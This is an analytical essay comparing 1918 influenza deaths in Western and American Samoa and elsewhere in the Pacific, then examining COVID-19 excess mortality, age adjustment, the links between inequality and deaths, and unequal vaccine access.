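A three-man inquiry, the Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919), traced the virus to the steamer *Talune*, which left Auckland on 30 October 1918 for its usual run through the islands. Influenza was already epidemic in the city, but New Zealand doctors did not yet have to report it, so the ship carried a clean bill of health. In Fiji, health officers found illness on board and quarantined the ship at two ports, but only loosely. Local passengers went ashore at Suva, and about 90 Fijian labourers came aboard to handle cargo for the rest of the trip. When the *Talune* anchored off Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, on 7 November, at least six passengers had influenza.

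The port health officer, Captain Atkinson, had never done the job and had received no instructions. Officials in Apia were following three different sets of regulations. One, from the 1890s, listed influenza as a quarantinable disease, but the later German rules did not. The ship's master, Captain Mawson, told Atkinson that some people had colds and seasickness, but did not mention the quarantine in Fiji. A steward let slip that passengers had had to stay aboard at Suva, but Atkinson concluded that the disease was in Suva and let everyone land.

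Influenza had become a reportable disease in New Zealand two days earlier. Atkinson later said he would have held the ship if he had known, but no New Zealand department had radioed Samoa. McLane writes in *A blunder which amounts to a crime* that the captain had told sick passengers and crew to hide their illness. The commission found only a "want of frankness" on board.

Two of the passengers died within two days. Within a week there was an epidemic on Upolu, the more populous of the two main islands, and it soon spread to the other, Savai'i. The commission counted 7,542 deaths by 31 December in a population of 38,178, or 19.8 per cent. It reported 19.6 per cent because it averaged the two islands' percentages without weighting them by population. It also thought that later deaths might bring the toll to 8,500, or 22 per cent, the figure used by the history site NZHistory. McLane's estimate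 of at least 24 per cent would require more than 9,100 deaths.

The commission's table implies that about 30 per cent of men, 22 per cent of women and 11 per cent of children died. Shanks reports in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that Samoa's leaders died at a much higher rate than the general population. High rank evidently did not protect Samoans, although the leaders' rate may have been higher partly because they were adults, who died more often than children. Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century*, cite an estimate that Samoans died at 16.5 times the European rate.

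### The American offers of help

On 20 November, Colonel Robert Logan, New Zealand's administrator, learned of a radiogram that John Poyer, the American governor in Pago Pago, had sent to the American consul in Apia. Poyer sent sympathy to a Mrs Mitchell, who was ill, announced a five-day quarantine for vessels from Apia and asked whether the Americans could be "of any service or assistance". Logan testified that he took this as an offer to help Mrs Mitchell. The Samoan Epidemic Commission accepted that the wording was ambiguous but held that he should have asked for help anyway. Pago Pago was ten hours away by steamer and had at least three naval doctors, as well as trained orderlies.

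Instead, on 28 November, Logan cut off wireless contact with Pago Pago. He said his only fit operator needed rest. The operator testified that he was working six hours a day and spending about twenty minutes of that on messages to Pago Pago. The commission suspected that Logan had acted in exasperation because the Americans would not take his mail without quarantine. According to McLane, a clearer offer came in early December, when all of American Samoa's medical staff volunteered to go, but the administration in Apia never acknowledged it.

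It is unclear how many lives they would have saved. Three doctors with about thirty assistants would have been a small team for more than 30,000 people, particularly a month into the epidemic. But many of the sick had nobody to feed or nurse them, and even untrained helpers could have done that work. The commission thought one doctor on Savai'i, who stayed at home handing out medicine, might have saved many lives just by visiting villages within three miles.

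According to RNZ (2018), when the head of a boarding school asked for food for sick children, Logan replied, "There is a dead horse at your gate, let them eat that." The commission found that he had mistaken convalescent girls at one school for idlers, but praised him for visiting villages, organising food and burying the dead himself.

### American Samoa's quarantine

Poyer had no orders from Washington about influenza. He read the newspapers that came by ship twice a month, followed the daily radio briefings, and at the end of October quarantined all ships from outside. The first test came on 3 November, when the *Sonoma* arrived from San Francisco after 14 cases and one death at sea. Naval staff isolated two passengers who still had pneumonia, held those bound for Western Samoa for five days and kept everyone else on board.

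On 23 November, Poyer extended a complete quarantine to all vessels from Western Samoa. Logan nevertheless sent his own boat over with mail for San Francisco. Poyer met it outside the harbour and told its master, from two boat-lengths away, that landing would mean five days' quarantine, and the boat returned to Western Samoa with the mail.

Controlling the harbour did not stop canoes. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) reports that some Western Samoans set out in them to seek refuge in the east. The navy had too few men to watch every beach, so Samoans there, backed by three district chiefs, Mauga, Satele and Tufele, patrolled the surrounding waters and sent every boat to Pago Pago for quarantine. McLane thinks the quarantine would have failed without them. This is hard to dispute, since one unnoticed landing could have been enough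 to start an outbreak.

The quarantine rules were stricter for Samoans than for white people. Healthy Samoans coming off a quarantined ship had to spend five days in the native hospital, while white residents could isolate at home. By January 1919, Samoan passengers from Apia had to quarantine for nine days and white passengers for five. Samoans complained, but Poyer's successor refused to change the policy and suggested that they were ungrateful.

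Sources disagree about when influenza reached American Samoa. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) dates its arrival to 1920, with no recorded deaths. Shanks and Brundage date it to 1926, when at least a quarter of the islanders fell ill and about one in 1,000 died. Either way, the death rate was at most a two-hundredth of Western Samoa's. The zero for 1918 covers only deaths within the territory, and some children from American Samoa died while at mission schools on Upolu.

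### The inquiry and its political consequences

The commission found that the Health or Defence Department had failed in its duty by not warning Samoa, that Mawson should have disclosed the quarantine in Fiji, and that Atkinson should have asked more questions. It thought that taking everyone's temperature would have needed only an hour and would have made it indefensible to let the ship in. Atkinson said that he had checked several of the crew and found their temperatures normal. The commissioners also noted that Britain had not warned Fiji before December and that the United States had not warned Pago Pago. Poyer therefore had no more official warning than Logan, although he had better newspapers. People in Apia learned how serious the pandemic was from the mail that the *Talune* brought.

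Logan left Samoa early in 1919. Resentment of New Zealand's rule later grew into the Mau, a movement that pressed for self-government through the 1920s and 1930s. In 1929 it petitioned King George V, and its first complaint was the influenza. Samoans also resented New Zealand for banishing their leaders and taking away chiefly titles. In December 1929, New Zealand police shot at unarmed protesters in Apia and killed at least nine people, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, while American Samoa remains a US territory. McLane argues that the pandemic contributed to their different political paths.

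New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, apologised for all of this at the fortieth anniversary of Samoa's independence. In her *Address to state luncheon, Samoa* (2002), she called the early administration "inept and incompetent" and the epidemic preventable. Samoa's government had mixed feelings about the apology. Prime Minister Tuilaepa Sailele implied that the two countries had already settled the matter in their Treaty of Friendship, according to RNZ's *Mixed reaction in Samoa to NZ government apology* (2002).

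### Māori and Europeans in New Zealand

American Samoans survived because they were never exposed to the virus at its deadliest, so we can't infer from their survival how they would have fared if infected. New Zealand offers better evidence about vulnerability because influenza spread throughout the country. Wilson and colleagues give death rates of 42.3 per 1,000 for Māori and 5.8 per 1,000 for Europeans, a mortality ratio of 7.3. The historian Geoffrey Rice puts the Māori rate at 49 per 1,000, which raises the ratio to 8.4. Even this may be too low, since many Māori deaths went unregistered.

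Most Māori lived in the countryside, where health services were scarce, while townspeople could often rely on organised care. Māori also had much higher rates of tuberculosis. To see how much living conditions mattered, Wilson and colleagues studied New Zealand's soldiers and found no evidence that Māori troops had worse rations, quarters or medical care than Europeans. The death rate was 25 per 1,000 among Māori soldiers and 11 per 1,000 among Europeans, a ratio of 2.3.

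The smaller gap in the army suggests that conditions at home accounted for much of the civilian one. The comparison is rough, because the army chose fit young men and the civilian rates aren't adjusted for age. But Māori soldiers still died at more than twice the European rate, so something besides wartime food and shelter contributed. Wilson and colleagues suggest tuberculosis and less previous contact with respiratory infections. The gap persisted in later influenza pandemics. Māori died at about 6 times the European rate in 1957, and in 2009 at 2.6 times the rate of New Zealanders who were neither Māori nor Pacific.

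### Other islands

McLeod and colleagues compared 11 places in the South Pacific. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before anyone landed, and as partial if people without symptoms could land at once. Their figure for Tonga, 840 deaths per 1,000, must be a misprint, so the table uses the range of 4 to 8 per cent from McLane's *Setting a Barricade against the East Wind* (2013). The New Caledonian rate comes from Shanks and Brundage.

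| Territory | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.8 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | about 1 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Tonga | None | 40–80 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Western Samoa | None | 200–240 |

All four places with strict quarantine had low death rates, even though influenza eventually reached them. Australia protected New Caledonia by holding ships before they left Australian ports. When the disease reached New Caledonia in 1921, about 80 per cent of the local population fell ill, but only 34 of the islands' roughly 33,000 inhabitants died. The virus may have weakened by then, or a different strain may have caused the outbreak. Either way, delaying the disease could still save lives.

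Delay did not help everywhere. Rotuma, a remote island north of Fiji, stopped all shipping from November 1918 to February 1919 and escaped the pandemic, but influenza killed 3.8 per cent of its people in 1927–28. In 1931 it killed 8.6 per cent of the people on Jaluit, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Shanks and Brundage think that people on isolated islands had been exposed to too few respiratory infections to build up useful immunity.

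Differences in immunity might also explain why death rates in places without quarantine ranged from 7.4 per 1,000 in New Zealand to more than 200 in Western Samoa. On Saipan, 12 per cent of the Chamorro people died but only 0.4 per cent of the Caroline Islanders. Shanks and Brundage (2012), in *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, attribute this gap largely to immunity, perhaps along with poverty, crowding and hunger. Tarantola, Horwood and colleagues (2018), in *Host and viral genetic diversity can contribute to explain 1918 influenza mortality*, propose genetic differences among people and viruses as a further explanation. None of these explanations has direct proof, because nobody at the time took samples that could settle the matter.

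### Why the two Samoas differed

Wealth cannot explain the gap. Western Samoa had the plantations, the traders and the cable link, while American Samoa sold a little dried coconut. If anything, the relationship between income and death rates across countries would predict a higher death rate in American Samoa. Colonial rule by itself cannot explain the gap either, since a foreign officer governed each territory and Samoans could remove neither of them. Their lives depended on an outside power's decisions, as the lives of other Pacific islanders later did during the era of nuclear testing.

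Commerce probably made quarantine harder in Western Samoa. Apia had three times as many foreign ships as Pago Pago, and a business community that would have resisted delays. German rule had also weakened the chiefs, so Logan had no obvious allies to patrol the coast. These are good reasons to doubt that Western Samoa could have kept influenza out for two years, but they are a weaker excuse for what happened on 7 November, when Atkinson only had to hold one ship with visibly sick passengers.

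Poyer's administration deserves credit, but the same system had failed in 1911, when measles reached American Samoa from Apia despite a rigid quarantine and killed 24 of every 1,000 people on the main island. The administration also had some luck in 1918. The *Talune* did not call at Pago Pago on that voyage, and the *Sonoma* was obviously carrying disease after 14 cases and a death at sea.

Two cases are too few to measure how much the governors, ships, traders, chiefs and size of the territories each mattered, because they all differed at once and each could have affected the others. Poyer, for example, may have acted boldly partly because no merchants stood in his way. The other quarantined islands make it more likely that quarantine itself saved lives, but we can't tell from them whether Poyer would have succeeded in Apia, or whether Logan, with fewer ships and stronger chiefs, would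 have closed the port.

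## COVID-19 deaths between and within countries

COVID-19, the disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, spread around the world from China early in 2020. By the end of 2021, governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from it. For much of the first year, Italy, Britain and the United States reported very high death rates while most African countries reported hardly any deaths, the reverse of the pattern in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Some rich countries really did badly, but many poor ones appeared safe in large part because deaths went unrecorded and their populations were young.

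### Counting the dead

A death is counted in the official toll only if somebody tests the patient, a doctor writes COVID-19 on the certificate and an office registers it. Rich countries mostly managed this. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries, estimated that they had 1.41 million excess deaths between mid-February 2020 and mid-February 2021, or 141 per 100,000 people. Officials attributed 1.26 million deaths to COVID-19, equal to 89 per cent of the estimated excess.

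In some countries, the official death toll could be too low by a factor of ten. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin, Owusu-Boaitey et al., 2022) cites studies of India that put actual deaths at about ten times the official count. In Zambia, researchers tested the bodies of people who had shown symptoms of COVID-19. Of those who tested positive, only one in ten appeared in the national register as a COVID-19 death.

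Excess mortality avoids this problem because it requires only a count of deaths from all causes. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 2.7 times the reported toll. In *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022) estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which produced that estimate, lowered it to 15.9 million in its 2024 Global Burden of Disease study. In *Income inequality and pandemics*, Ataguba, Birungi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 300 excess deaths per 100,000 people by July 2023, which would be about 24 million worldwide.

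Many countries do not have a full count of deaths from all causes either, so researchers had to predict one. They used countries with good records to work out how deaths varied with information that exists almost everywhere, such as reported COVID-19 deaths, then applied the same relationship to countries without records. Msemburi's team modeled each country's monthly deaths as an overdispersed Poisson count, meaning a random count that varies more than chance alone would make it, and used Bayesian methods to calculate how uncertain each prediction was. Countries with good records are mostly richer, though, and nobody can check whether the relationship holds in a country that registers few of its deaths.

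Three estimates of India's pandemic deaths are all many times the official toll, but they differ from one another by up to two million. *Preliminary Analysis of Excess Mortality in India During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Leffler, Lykins and colleagues, 2022) used data from 18 states to estimate about 199 pandemic deaths per 100,000 people by the end of August 2021, with a range from 146 to 264. At that rate, about 2.8 million people would have died nationwide, compared with an official toll of around 440,000. The Seattle institute's 2022 estimate for India was about 4.1 million by the end of 2021. The WHO's was 4.7 million, which the Indian government rejected.

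### Young countries and old ones

COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people than to young ones. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, estimated it at 0.01 per cent at age 25, 0.4 per cent at 55, 1.4 per cent at 65, 4.6 per cent at 75 and 15 per cent at 85. These figures, which come mainly from rich countries, fit a simple equation, with the infection fatality rate (IFR) as a percentage:

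log₁₀(IFR) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

Each extra year of age multiplies the risk of death by about 1.13, so the risk doubles roughly every six years. According to *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a later review, about 90 per cent of the variation in fatality rates between places reflects the age of the population and how widely the virus spread among the most vulnerable age groups.

Two hypothetical countries of a million people each show how much age structure can distort a comparison of death rates. At every age, people in the younger country are twice as likely to die as people in the older one.

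| Age | Younger country: people | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths | Older country: people | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 800,000 | 10 | 80 | 600,000 | 5 | 30 |
| 50 to 69 | 160,000 | 200 | 320 | 200,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 70 and over | 40,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 | 223 | 2,230 |

The crude death rate, which ignores age, is 120 per 100,000 in the younger country and 223 in the older one, a mortality ratio of 0.54. If the younger country had the older country's death rate at each age, 40 + 160 + 400 = 600 people would have died there. In fact 1,200 died, so the age-adjusted ratio is 2.

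At a given age, the infection fatality rate was about twice as high in developing countries as in rich ones, according to a 2022 study by Levin and colleagues. The study used 62 antibody surveys from 25 developing countries to estimate how many people had caught the virus by February 2021, then divided deaths by infections. By the equation above, an infected 59-year-old in one of these countries faced roughly the same risk of death as an infected 65-year-old in a rich country.

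Old people in rich countries had also caught the virus much less often than younger adults, presumably because they could keep away from others. In most of the developing countries, old people had caught it about as often as younger adults. Across all ages, the typical infection fatality rate was about 0.5 per cent in both groups of countries, because the developing countries' younger populations roughly offset their poorer care and the greater spread among their old people.

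The method works only where officials record deaths fairly well, which excludes many of the poorest countries. In India, fatality rates in Chennai and the state of Karnataka were a fifth and a twentieth of what the model predicted, and excess mortality data suggest that uncounted deaths were a large part of the reason. Such undercounting would make the true gap with rich countries wider than twofold.

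Age could hide an even larger gap in the countries with the youngest populations. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities and health system*, predicted fatality rates from people's age, sex and existing illnesses. The rates ranged from 0.11 per cent in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07 per cent in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. They treated the African figure as a minimum because they had assumed that patients would get the hospital care available in a rich country. Even if the true African rate was five times as high, it would have been about half the rate predicted for the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

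*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) makes the same adjustment as in the example above for 183 countries, dividing each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number expected if people of each age had died at the American rate. The average ratio was 3.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 2.9 in North Africa and the Middle East, and 2.85 in sub-Saharan Africa. On these figures, sub-Saharan Africa, which had seemed to escape the pandemic, had nearly three times the American death rate after adjusting for age.

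That number for Africa is less reliable than it looks. It comes from the Seattle institute's estimates, which are predictions for most of the continent because few African countries register most of their deaths. The comparison also sets African excess deaths from all causes against American deaths from COVID-19 alone.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied only 59 countries with complete monthly records to avoid relying on modelled deaths. They measured excess deaths as a percentage of the deaths each country would normally have had. This partly corrects for age differences between countries, because older populations have more deaths in any year. Emerging economies had higher excess mortality than advanced ones in 2020 and 2021, and the gap was widest in 2021. From 2022 to 2024 there was no consistent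 difference. The 59 countries are mostly among the world's richer ones, so the study provides little evidence about the poorest.

Jang's team also subtracted official COVID-19 deaths from excess deaths. The remainder was close to zero in advanced economies, but about 10 per cent of normal mortality in the typical emerging economy in 2020 and 2021. They attribute this to disrupted health care and general strain, though some of it may be unrecorded COVID-19 deaths.

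Differences in age and record-keeping do not explain every rich country's death toll. Of the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma's team compared, the United States had the 41st lowest age-adjusted ratio. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four lowest. All three are island countries that could control who came in, as Australia had done in 1918.

### Rich and poor in the same country

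Comparisons within one country are easier to trust, because everyone lives under the same government and usually the same system for registering deaths. Mena and colleagues (2021, *Science*) compared rich and poor municipalities in Santiago, Chile. People in the poor municipalities cut their movements less during lockdowns and waited longer for test results. Mortality was higher there whether the researchers counted COVID-19 deaths or excess deaths, so differences in record-keeping between municipalities cannot explain the gap. Young people who caught the virus were also more likely to die of it if they lived in a poor municipality.

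The Global Council on Inequality, AIDS and Pandemics' *Breaking the inequality-pandemic cycle* (2025) collects similar findings from other countries. The council is a group of economists, health researchers and politicians set up in 2023 by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS. In Brazil, antibody surveys in mid-2020 found that the poorest fifth of people were more than twice as likely to have caught the virus as the richest fifth. Indigenous Brazilians were nearly five times as likely to test positive as white Brazilians. Differences that large in infection rates would produce a big gap in deaths even if everyone infected had the same chance of survival. A study of high-income countries, with data on 53 million people, found that migrants' risk of infection was 84 per cent higher than that of other residents.

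In Sweden, people with lower incomes were more likely to end up in intensive care between March 2020 and March 2022. The gap remained after researchers accounted for vaccination.

*Large and unequal life expectancy declines during the COVID-19 pandemic in India in 2020* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of about 765,000 people from a national household survey that asked families about recent deaths. It estimates that mortality was 17 per cent higher in 2020 than in 2019, and that life expectancy at birth fell by 2.6 years. The estimated fall was 1.3 years for high-caste Hindus, 2.7 for Scheduled Castes (the groups once called untouchable), 4.1 for Scheduled Tribes and 5.4 for Muslims.

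In one study of India, women lost 3.1 years of life expectancy and men lost 2.1. This pattern is unusual, since men were more likely to die of COVID-19 in most countries, but it resembles Bombay in 1918, where young women died at a higher rate than young men. India's health ministry rejected the study, saying its sample did not represent the country. Since life expectancy reflects deaths from every cause, the losses may include deaths of people who could not get treatment for other conditions. The study ends before India's worst wave, in the spring of 2021.

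White Americans are older on average than Black Americans, so crude death rates hide much of the racial gap in the United States. After adjustment for age, Black Americans died of COVID-19 at about twice the white rate in 2020. *Variation in COVID-19 Mortality in the US by Race and Ethnicity and Educational Attainment* (Feldman and Bassett, 2021) calculates that if all adults over 25 had died of COVID-19 at the rate of white college graduates, there would have been 48 per cent fewer deaths in 2020, and 71 per cent fewer among racial and ethnic minorities. The figure for all adults is so high partly because white people without degrees also died at much higher rates than white graduates.

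The racial gap then narrowed. In October 2022, a Washington Post analysis of federal data found that the age-adjusted death rate had been higher for white people than for Black people during part of late 2021. Much of the narrowing happened because more white people were dying, so the smaller gap does not by itself show that Black people had become safer.

In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics compared occupations using COVID-19 deaths registered between March and December 2020. The age-adjusted death rate was 31.4 per 100,000 among men aged 20 to 64, and 66.3 among those in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and security guards. These men could seldom work from home, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the job from that of health, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The Global Council on Inequality, AIDS and Pandemics attributes part of the link between deprived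 areas and high mortality in England to overcrowded housing.

Several of these gaps are around twofold, while the average odds ratio across studies of the 1918 and 2009 influenza pandemics was 1.4. We can't conclude from this that COVID-19 was the more unequal disease, because the influenza figure averages every study that met set criteria, including those that found no gap, while the COVID-19 studies here are prominent examples.

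### Did inequality predict which countries lost most?

The council claims that more unequal countries lose more people overall. Higher death rates among poor people within a country do not by themselves show this. Five of the council's members repeated the claim in July 2026 in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an opinion article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In it, Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues write that economic inequality predicted COVID-19 deaths, while preparedness scores and the overall level of poverty did not. Their main example is the United States, which ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, a rating of how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, but had a COVID-19 death rate more than twice the global average. Vietnam, Mauritius, Uruguay, Ethiopia and Norway ranked lower and did better.

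The Gini index, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. UNAIDS's *Failing to tackle inequality puts countries in pandemic danger, new research shows* (2026) reports that each extra point was associated with about 12.5 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, and that the link was just as strong when the researchers accounted for poverty and preparedness.

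The council's 2025 report relied on an earlier study by Ataguba and colleagues, who compared excess mortality in 151 countries in 2020 and 2021 with the Gini index of pre-tax income. They found a positive relationship only after controlling for each country's income group, health spending and region, and it was not statistically significant within Africa. Each additional Gini point was associated with about 2.5 more deaths per 100,000, a fifth of the 2026 figure. Because the estimates vary this much between analyses, they are a poor guide to how many lives a more equal country would save.

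The controls did not include age, the obvious confounder. Poor countries tend to have young populations, which keeps their crude death rates down and can make poverty look harmless. Countries with high preparedness scores tend to have older populations, which can make preparedness look useless. The two negative findings, on poverty and preparedness, are therefore roughly what you would expect from data not adjusted for age, even if both factors mattered a great deal. Ethiopia's good result is partly due to its young population and few registered deaths.

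Correcting for missing deaths changes the apparent relationship between preparedness and COVID-19 mortality. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* examined death rates 300 days after each country's first case. A 10 per cent higher score on the preparedness index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths, but with 7 per cent fewer deaths after correction for missing deaths and 10 per cent fewer after further adjustment for age. Only the last result was close to statistical significance. Ledesma and colleagues found the same reversal in excess mortality, whose correlation with preparedness went from slightly positive (0.11) to clearly negative (−0.39) after they adjusted for age.

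The apparent effect of preparedness also depends on when a study stops counting deaths. Kavanagh and his co-authors cite Haider, Yavlinsky, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, for the claim that preparedness made no difference. That study counted deaths only up to 1 July 2020, and the virus had by then done most of its damage in well-connected countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain for longer. Better-prepared countries had higher death rates early on. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation between preparedness and death rates, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries had lower rates.

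The evidence that preparedness helped depends on which death estimates are used and which countries are compared. When Ledesma's team replaced the Seattle estimates with those of the WHO or The Economist, which lean more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, the link with the overall score disappeared. Jang's team found a link in the early years across all 59 countries, but it weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The score may largely measure how rich and well run a country is. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Some of Ledesma's co-authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index, and some of Ataguba's work for or with UNAIDS.

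Leaving out age probably biases the finding on inequality in the opposite direction. The most unequal countries, such as Namibia and Botswana, are mostly young, which would hide some of the harm from inequality. Ledesma's results fit this. After adjustment for age and national income, countries with less inequality had lower excess mortality, but the link with government effectiveness looked about twice as strong. The researchers tested each measure separately, so their results can't show whether inequality would still matter among equally well-governed countries. Inequality is also one component of the preparedness index, so it is odd to treat the two as competing explanations.

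The Cato Institute's *Does Economic Inequality Really Worsen Pandemics* disputes the council's claim. Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes most redistribution, tried to repeat Ataguba's analysis with revised data and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Extending the period to the end of 2023 made the estimate slightly negative, but still not statistically significant. Cato rightly objects that the original study ignored age, obesity and other influences on mortality, but its own analysis doesn't adjust for age either. It therefore shows that the original result is fragile, but leaves open whether inequality matters.

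Cato's objection about American states is stronger. A chart in the council's report shows that more unequal states had higher COVID-19 mortality in 2020, with inequality accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Cato found that this share fell to about a tenth in 2021 and 2022 and to nothing in 2023. Other factors may help explain the 2020 pattern. New York, for example, is very unequal, but it is also dense and receives many international travellers, and the virus arrived there before people were prepared.

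Even with better data, it would be hard to separate the effect of inequality from that of poverty. An extra thousand dollars probably protects a poor family much more than a rich one. If so, of two countries with the same average income, the more unequal one will have more deaths simply because more of its people are poor. The council tried to separate the two effects by controlling for the share of people living on less than $3 a day, and inequality still predicted deaths. But that threshold misses most of the poor in a country like Brazil, who live on more than $3 a day in crowded housing and cannot work from home. The 2025 report, which is more careful here than the 2026 article, concludes that poverty and inequality probably both play a part and that the relationship needs more study.

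*Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) compared infection fatality rates in New York City with those in several other cities and countries, and also found that they varied with inequality, as well as with income. New Yorkers under 65 were more likely to die once infected than people of the same age in most of the other places. Comparing people of similar age avoids the largest flaw in the country-level studies, but this study covers too few places to settle the question. The evidence that poor people died at higher rates is much stronger than the evidence that inequality raises a country's total deaths.

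### Lost income

People also lost their livelihoods in the pandemic, and being young did not protect them. The council estimates that the pandemic pushed 165 million people into poverty, while the fortunes of the very richest grew by over 25 per cent. Women, informal workers and ethnic minorities lost the most work and income. In the crowded suburbs of Harare, Zimbabwe, residents had to choose between risking hunger by obeying the lockdown and risking infection by going out to earn money.

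Governments differed greatly in how much they could do to offset the losses. High-income countries spent four times as much as low-income ones to counter the effects of the pandemic, presumably as a share of national income, since the gap in dollars was far larger. Kavanagh and colleagues add that during the pandemic low- and middle-income countries paid much more to creditors in rich countries than they received in global health funding. By 2025 developing countries owed about $3 trillion, and more than half of low-income countries were struggling to repay their debts or at high risk of it.

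Such losses can last for years. An International Monetary Fund study of five earlier outbreaks, including SARS, Ebola and Zika, found that income inequality rose after each one and peaked about five years later. None of those outbreaks closed workplaces worldwide as COVID-19 did, so its effects may last for a shorter or longer time.

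## COVID-19 vaccines: who was protected first

Britain gave the first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020, within a year of the first reported cases. Most of the pandemic's deaths came after that date. How soon people could get a vaccine depended heavily on where they lived.

### How governments and companies allocated the doses

During 2020, while trials were still running, the United States, Britain, the European Union and other rich buyers signed advance purchase agreements, which reserved doses of vaccines that might never work. They backed several candidates at once, and Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. The money helped companies build up production before they had any results, which probably brought vaccines sooner for everyone but also gave the buyers priority for doses.

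Poorer countries relied mainly on COVAX, a scheme that the WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and share them out. Donors paid for the poorest members' doses. COVAX aimed to cover 20 per cent of the people in those countries by the end of 2021, and the WHO later set a target of 40 per cent for every country by the same date. Many countries missed both targets. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, blame rich countries' large share of the supply, manufacturers that broke their contracts with COVAX, and unpredictable deliveries of doses close to expiry. *COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by investing earlier in vaccine development. That may be right, but much of its money came from governments that were competing with it for doses.

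Export restrictions made the shortage worse. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as India's worst wave began, the government held back exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. The European Union required export licences, and Italy refused one for a shipment to Australia. India's decision shows that poorer countries also put their own people first when they had the factories to do so.

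In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Supporters expected this to let more factories make vaccines. Drug companies and the European Union replied that shortages of ingredients, equipment and expertise, rather than patents, were limiting production. In June 2022, after the worst of the vaccine shortage had passed, the organisation's members agreed only to make it easier for developing countries to override vaccine patents.

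Patents were evidently not the only barrier. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet a year later no other company was selling a copy of its vaccine. Early in 2022 the South African company Afrigen made a laboratory batch without Moderna's help, which suggests that others could have started much sooner if Moderna had taught them how. According to *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022), another problem was that the countries that financed and produced vaccines had little reason to expand production once they had enough for themselves.

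### Coverage in 2021 and 2022

The table combines figures from Watson and colleagues, who left out China, with figures from *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023).

| Countries by income | Doses per 100 people, 1 October 2021 | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 | Fully vaccinated, 1 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | over 100 | 68.8% | 77% (with upper-middle) |
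| Upper-middle | over 100 | 50.1% | 77% (with high) |
| Lower-middle | just over 40 | 29.8% | 50% (with low) |
| Low | 3.6 | 3.6% | 50% (with lower-middle) |

Low-income countries had about 8 per cent of the world's people but had given less than 1 per cent of the world's COVID-19 vaccine doses by October 2021. A year later, only one low-income country in ten had vaccinated 40 per cent of its people, a level that rich countries as a group had passed in the summer of 2021.

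### Turning delay into deaths

Researchers have to model how many people would have died if the doses had gone elsewhere, because nobody can observe it. Watson and colleagues divided the populations of 185 countries and territories by age and by whether people were susceptible, infected or recovered. For each country, they estimated the underlying rate of spread that would explain the recorded deaths. They then simulated the epidemic without vaccines, using the same rate.

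Vaccination prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths in its first year, out of 31.4 million that would otherwise have occurred, based on excess mortality. The estimate based only on reported COVID-19 deaths was 14.4 million. By the excess-mortality estimate, vaccines saved 66 lives per 10,000 people in high-income countries and 2.7 in low-income ones.

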